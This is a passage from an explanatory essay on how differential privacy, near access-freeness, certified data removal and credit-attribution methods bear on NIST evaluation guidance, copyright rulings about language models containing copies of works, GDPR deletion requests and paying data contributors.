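In March 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which covers how a buyer or user should judge a vendor's claim of differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database.

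NIST's December 2023 draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. The top level contains ε and the privacy unit, which together measure the guarantee's strength most directly. The middle level contains the algorithm's correctness and the system's security, and the bottom level contains access control, the assumptions about whom to trust, and how the data was collected. Each part depends on those below it. For example, if someone steals the raw training data, the guarantee is worthless however small ε is.

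The draft gives an example of two guarantees that have the same ε and δ but can't be compared because their units differ. A buyer likewise can't directly compare VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence with another model's ε of 2 per user.

NIST described the draft as a first step toward standards that would prescribe parameter settings, and toward certification for people who cannot interpret ε themselves. Certification would require access to the training process. Cebere and colleagues describe an "accountability gap", in which regulators depend on the companies they are supposed to check to cooperate voluntarily.

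### When a model contains a copy

In copyright law, extraction matters more than influence. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than one hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. Most concern copying works for training. But if the finished model also contains copies, the developer may need permission to distribute the model itself.

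In November 2025, two courts reached opposite results on whether an AI model can be a copy of works it was trained on. The High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, that ChatGPT's models contained copies of song lyrics and reproduced them in answer to simple prompts.

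The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different claims. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because making it involved copying, and the judge rejected this. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. Both are first-instance rulings. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Munich ruling was also open to appeal. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet confronted the question.

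Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, in which a model counts as containing a copy of a work only when the work is straightforward to extract. A model's parameters store statistical relationships instead of files, and existing law gives little help in deciding whether such relationships amount to a copy. Lemley and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Their prediction fits both rulings, since lyrics were easy to extract from ChatGPT and Getty's claim did not rest on extraction.

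Ease of extraction is a matter of degree. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-parameter language model the start of a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, and two versions with tiny differences had 14.8% and 6.7%, so the model completes the passage exactly or almost exactly more than 35% of the time. The standard extraction test would count this as a failure to extract, because it checks only the most likely continuation, which differs from the book by one punctuation mark. A passage with a probability of 0.2% would take about 500 attempts to extract, and a court would have to decide whether that is still straightforward.

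In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object to treating any successful extraction as proof of a copy. They compare a model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file contains all the information in a book but arguably isn't a copy of it. Researchers who extract books also often prompt the model with passages from those books, so some of the information comes from the prompt. Haviv and colleagues would judge a model by its outputs. Under US law, a factual news article has "thin" protection, mainly against near-exact copying, while a novel has "thick" protection that extends to its characters and plot.

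A DP guarantee could be strong evidence that extraction is not straightforward. Suppose a long passage occurs in only one of VaultGemma's training sequences, and a model not trained on it would almost never write it. The guarantee then limits the chance of reproducing it to about one in ten billion per attempt, averaged over possible training runs. But the published guarantee sets no limit for a passage that occurs in 13 or more sequences. Famous lyrics and novels, the works most likely to end up in court, appear on far more web pages than that.

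### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee designed for copyright. It builds on the US rule that infringement requires access to the original work, so someone who independently writes the same text has not infringed. For each protected work C, the developer chooses a "safe" model trained without access to C. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, in the strictest version,

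Pr[the model answers prompt x with y] ≤ 2^k · Pr[the safe model for C answers x with y]

for every work C and every answer y. If the safe model would almost never write a certain poem, neither will the deployed one.

The near access-freeness inequality resembles the DP inequality with 2^k in place of e^ε and no δ. But DP limits what anyone can learn from the parameters, while near access-freeness limits only the answers. It also applies in only one direction, so a work may make an answer much less likely but not much more likely.

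One way to achieve it is similar to voting. The developer splits the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and trains a model on each. The deployed system gives each answer y the probability

min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models' probabilities for y, and Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all answers. At least one model never saw the work, and the deployed probability is at most that model's probability divided by Z. The guarantee therefore holds with k = log₂(1/Z).

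Suppose the first model recites a poem from its half of the training data with probability 0.30, the second would write it with probability 10⁻²⁰, and Z is 0.6. The combined system then recites the poem with probability below 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and k is about 0.7. If the system combines the models one token at a time, the guarantee weakens as answers get longer. With Z = 0.9 at every token, k reaches about 15 after 100 tokens, so the system could be nearly 38,000 times as likely as the second model to recite the poem. Even then, it would almost never do so, because the second model's probability is so small.

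The main objection is that copyright protects expression, not every kind of influence (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?*). Anyone may learn facts, ideas and methods from a protected book and use them. If only one book explains a method, near access-freeness prevents the model from reliably explaining that method, even in different words, which would be lawful. Parody and quotation can also be lawful, even though both depend heavily on the original.

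The guarantee can also be too weak. Haviv and colleagues discuss image generators that draw recognizable characters, such as Super Mario, without reproducing any particular training picture. Removing one picture of Mario leaves thousands of others, so the safe model for that picture draws Mario too. The deployed model can meet the guarantee with k = 0 and still infringe the copyright in the character. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat all pictures of Mario as a single work.

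Supporters can more easily answer the complaint that a guarantee forbids some lawful outputs than the complaint that it permits some infringing ones. Forbidding lawful outputs makes the model less capable, but the guarantee can still be a useful defense in court. It is not a defense against claims over the infringing outputs it permits.

The limit also weakens over repeated queries, because it applies to each answer separately. Someone who requests a text in 50 pieces, each with k = 1, faces a combined limit of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Cohen's alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never been trained on it. Differential privacy provides this protection, but only if at most one training item derives from each protected work.

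### Tracing a harmful behavior

If a model gives dangerous medical advice, attribution can identify training examples that may have contributed to it, and retraining without them can confirm that they mattered. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* reports a similar caution from the computer scientist Ivan Habernal about the earlier step of establishing that a book was in the training data. Membership inference can provide evidence of this, but not definitive proof.

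Certificates and DP are better at showing that a training example was not to blame. If a dangerous answer has a certified radius of four, removing any four training examples would not have changed it, so no group that small was necessary for it. With DP at an ε of at most 0.69 (ln 2) per document and a negligible δ, no document can have more than doubled the probability of the answer. This would be a good defense for the author of one web page, but a poor one for the developer, who chose the whole dataset.

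### Paying contributors

Paying sources for training data requires dividing credit among them, and removal effects are a poor way to divide it. If two newspapers publish the same fact and either article is enough to teach it, the model still learns the fact when one article is removed, so paying each newspaper for its removal effect would give both of them nothing.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, pays each contributor to a dataset according to the average improvement its data brings when contributors are added in random order. If two newspapers contribute the same article, each gets half the payment. But if one of them publishes the article twice and each copy is treated as a separate contributor, that newspaper gets two thirds. Counting each newspaper as one contributor restores the equal split.

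Using larger units, such as suppliers instead of documents, also makes the calculation feasible. Five suppliers give only 32 possible combinations of datasets, so a developer could train a small model on each. An exact calculation for a million documents is impossible, and estimates would have the same weaknesses as attribution methods.

A payment system that rewards only the top source would suit facts better than style. In Berdoz and colleagues' test, one extra training step on the highest-ranked Wikipedia text changed a passage's probability by 134%, and a step on the top 20 texts changed it by 77%. For a model trained on literature, the change grew from 98% with one text to 471% with 20, while random texts changed it by about 43% in both cases. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages.

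### Honoring deletion requests

In many circumstances, the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Deleting a record from a stored dataset is easy, but a model trained on it may retain some of its influence. Retraining the model without the record removes that influence completely, but requires repeating the whole training run.

Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define a cheaper standard. After deletion, the model must be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data, in the same sense as in DP:

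Pr[model after deletion ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model retrained without the data ∈ O] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. For linear models, they subtract the example's estimated influence and rely on noise added during training to hide the remaining error. The estimate closely resembles the influence function, but here a proof limits its error.

A differentially private model meets this standard for one privacy unit without any change. The protection weakens as erasure requests accumulate. If the unit is a person and ε is 0.1, ten requests bring the combined ε to 1 and a hundred bring it to 10, so the developer must eventually retrain. The law does not mention ε, and a developer would still have to persuade an authority that leaving the model unchanged counts as erasure.

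Splitting the data among separate models reduces the retraining needed for exact deletion. If 20 models vote, the developer has to retrain only the one that used the deleted example. Deletion requests affecting all 20 parts of the data would still require retraining every model. Other methods of machine unlearning adjust the finished model directly, and Habernal warns that they may change other aspects of its behavior, including its safety.

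### Small influences and large groups

When a strong guarantee covers each example, no single example has much influence to reward or blame. At ε = 0.01 per article, adding or removing one article can change a probability of 50% by only about half a percentage point, so a developer could fairly tell the author that the article made almost no difference. But if a publisher supplied 5,000 articles, their combined ε is 50, which is too large to usefully limit their joint effect. The developer can't use the guarantee to argue that the publisher contributed nothing, and someone who supplied 5,000 poisoned articles can't use it to avoid blame.

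Responsibility therefore has to rest with sources, suppliers and the developer. Assigning it requires records of where each example came from, which differential privacy does not provide. It also requires deciding which sources to group together, since two websites with the same owner could count as one supplier or two.

### Crediting a few examples and bounding the rest

Livni, Moran, Nissim and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, propose a compromise. The training algorithm produces a model and a list of at most k credited examples. Those examples may have any amount of influence, perhaps because their owners agreed to this in return for payment. For every other example z, one version of the guarantee requires that

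Pr[A(D) ∈ O, given that z is not credited] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without z) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same in reverse. With k = 0 this is ordinary differential privacy. If the developer fixes the k examples in advance, it is private training with some public data. The algorithm can also choose them itself after seeing the data.

Stable compression is the simplest form of the last case. The algorithm selects a few examples that determine the whole model, and removing any other example leaves the selection unchanged. Suppose a hospital wants to learn the dose above which a drug causes harm. Patients were unharmed at 10, 20 and 30 milligrams and harmed at 42, 55 and 70. The algorithm sets the limit at 42, the lowest harmful dose, and credits the patient who received it. Removing that patient would raise the limit to 55, but removing any other patient would change neither the limit nor the credit.

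The other five patients therefore have no influence at all, which is a stronger guarantee than DP with any positive ε. Learning such limits is easy if one patient is allowed to have a large, acknowledged influence. But if a dose can be any real number, no differentially private algorithm can learn them reliably for every possible distribution of doses, however many patients there are.

Nobody has shown how to train a large language model this way. The list of credited examples might also be very long. In Feldman's calculation, 17% of 50,000 examples are the only ones of their kind, so if a model learned all of their labels, the list would have to include about 8,500 examples. A list that long would be of little use as a citation, but it could still serve as a record of whom to pay.

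Naming a few sources for each answer is easier than naming a few for the whole model. Suppose a developer trains a model with DP and adds a search tool that retrieves the five documents most relevant to each question. If a document's relevance score depends only on the document and the question, removing a document that the tool did not retrieve leaves the five unchanged. The five can then influence the answer without limit, and the system can cite them or pay their owners. Every other document can affect the answer only through training, where the DP guarantee limits its influence. The scores could not use statistics from the whole collection, such as how rare each word is, because these would let other documents affect which five the tool selects.
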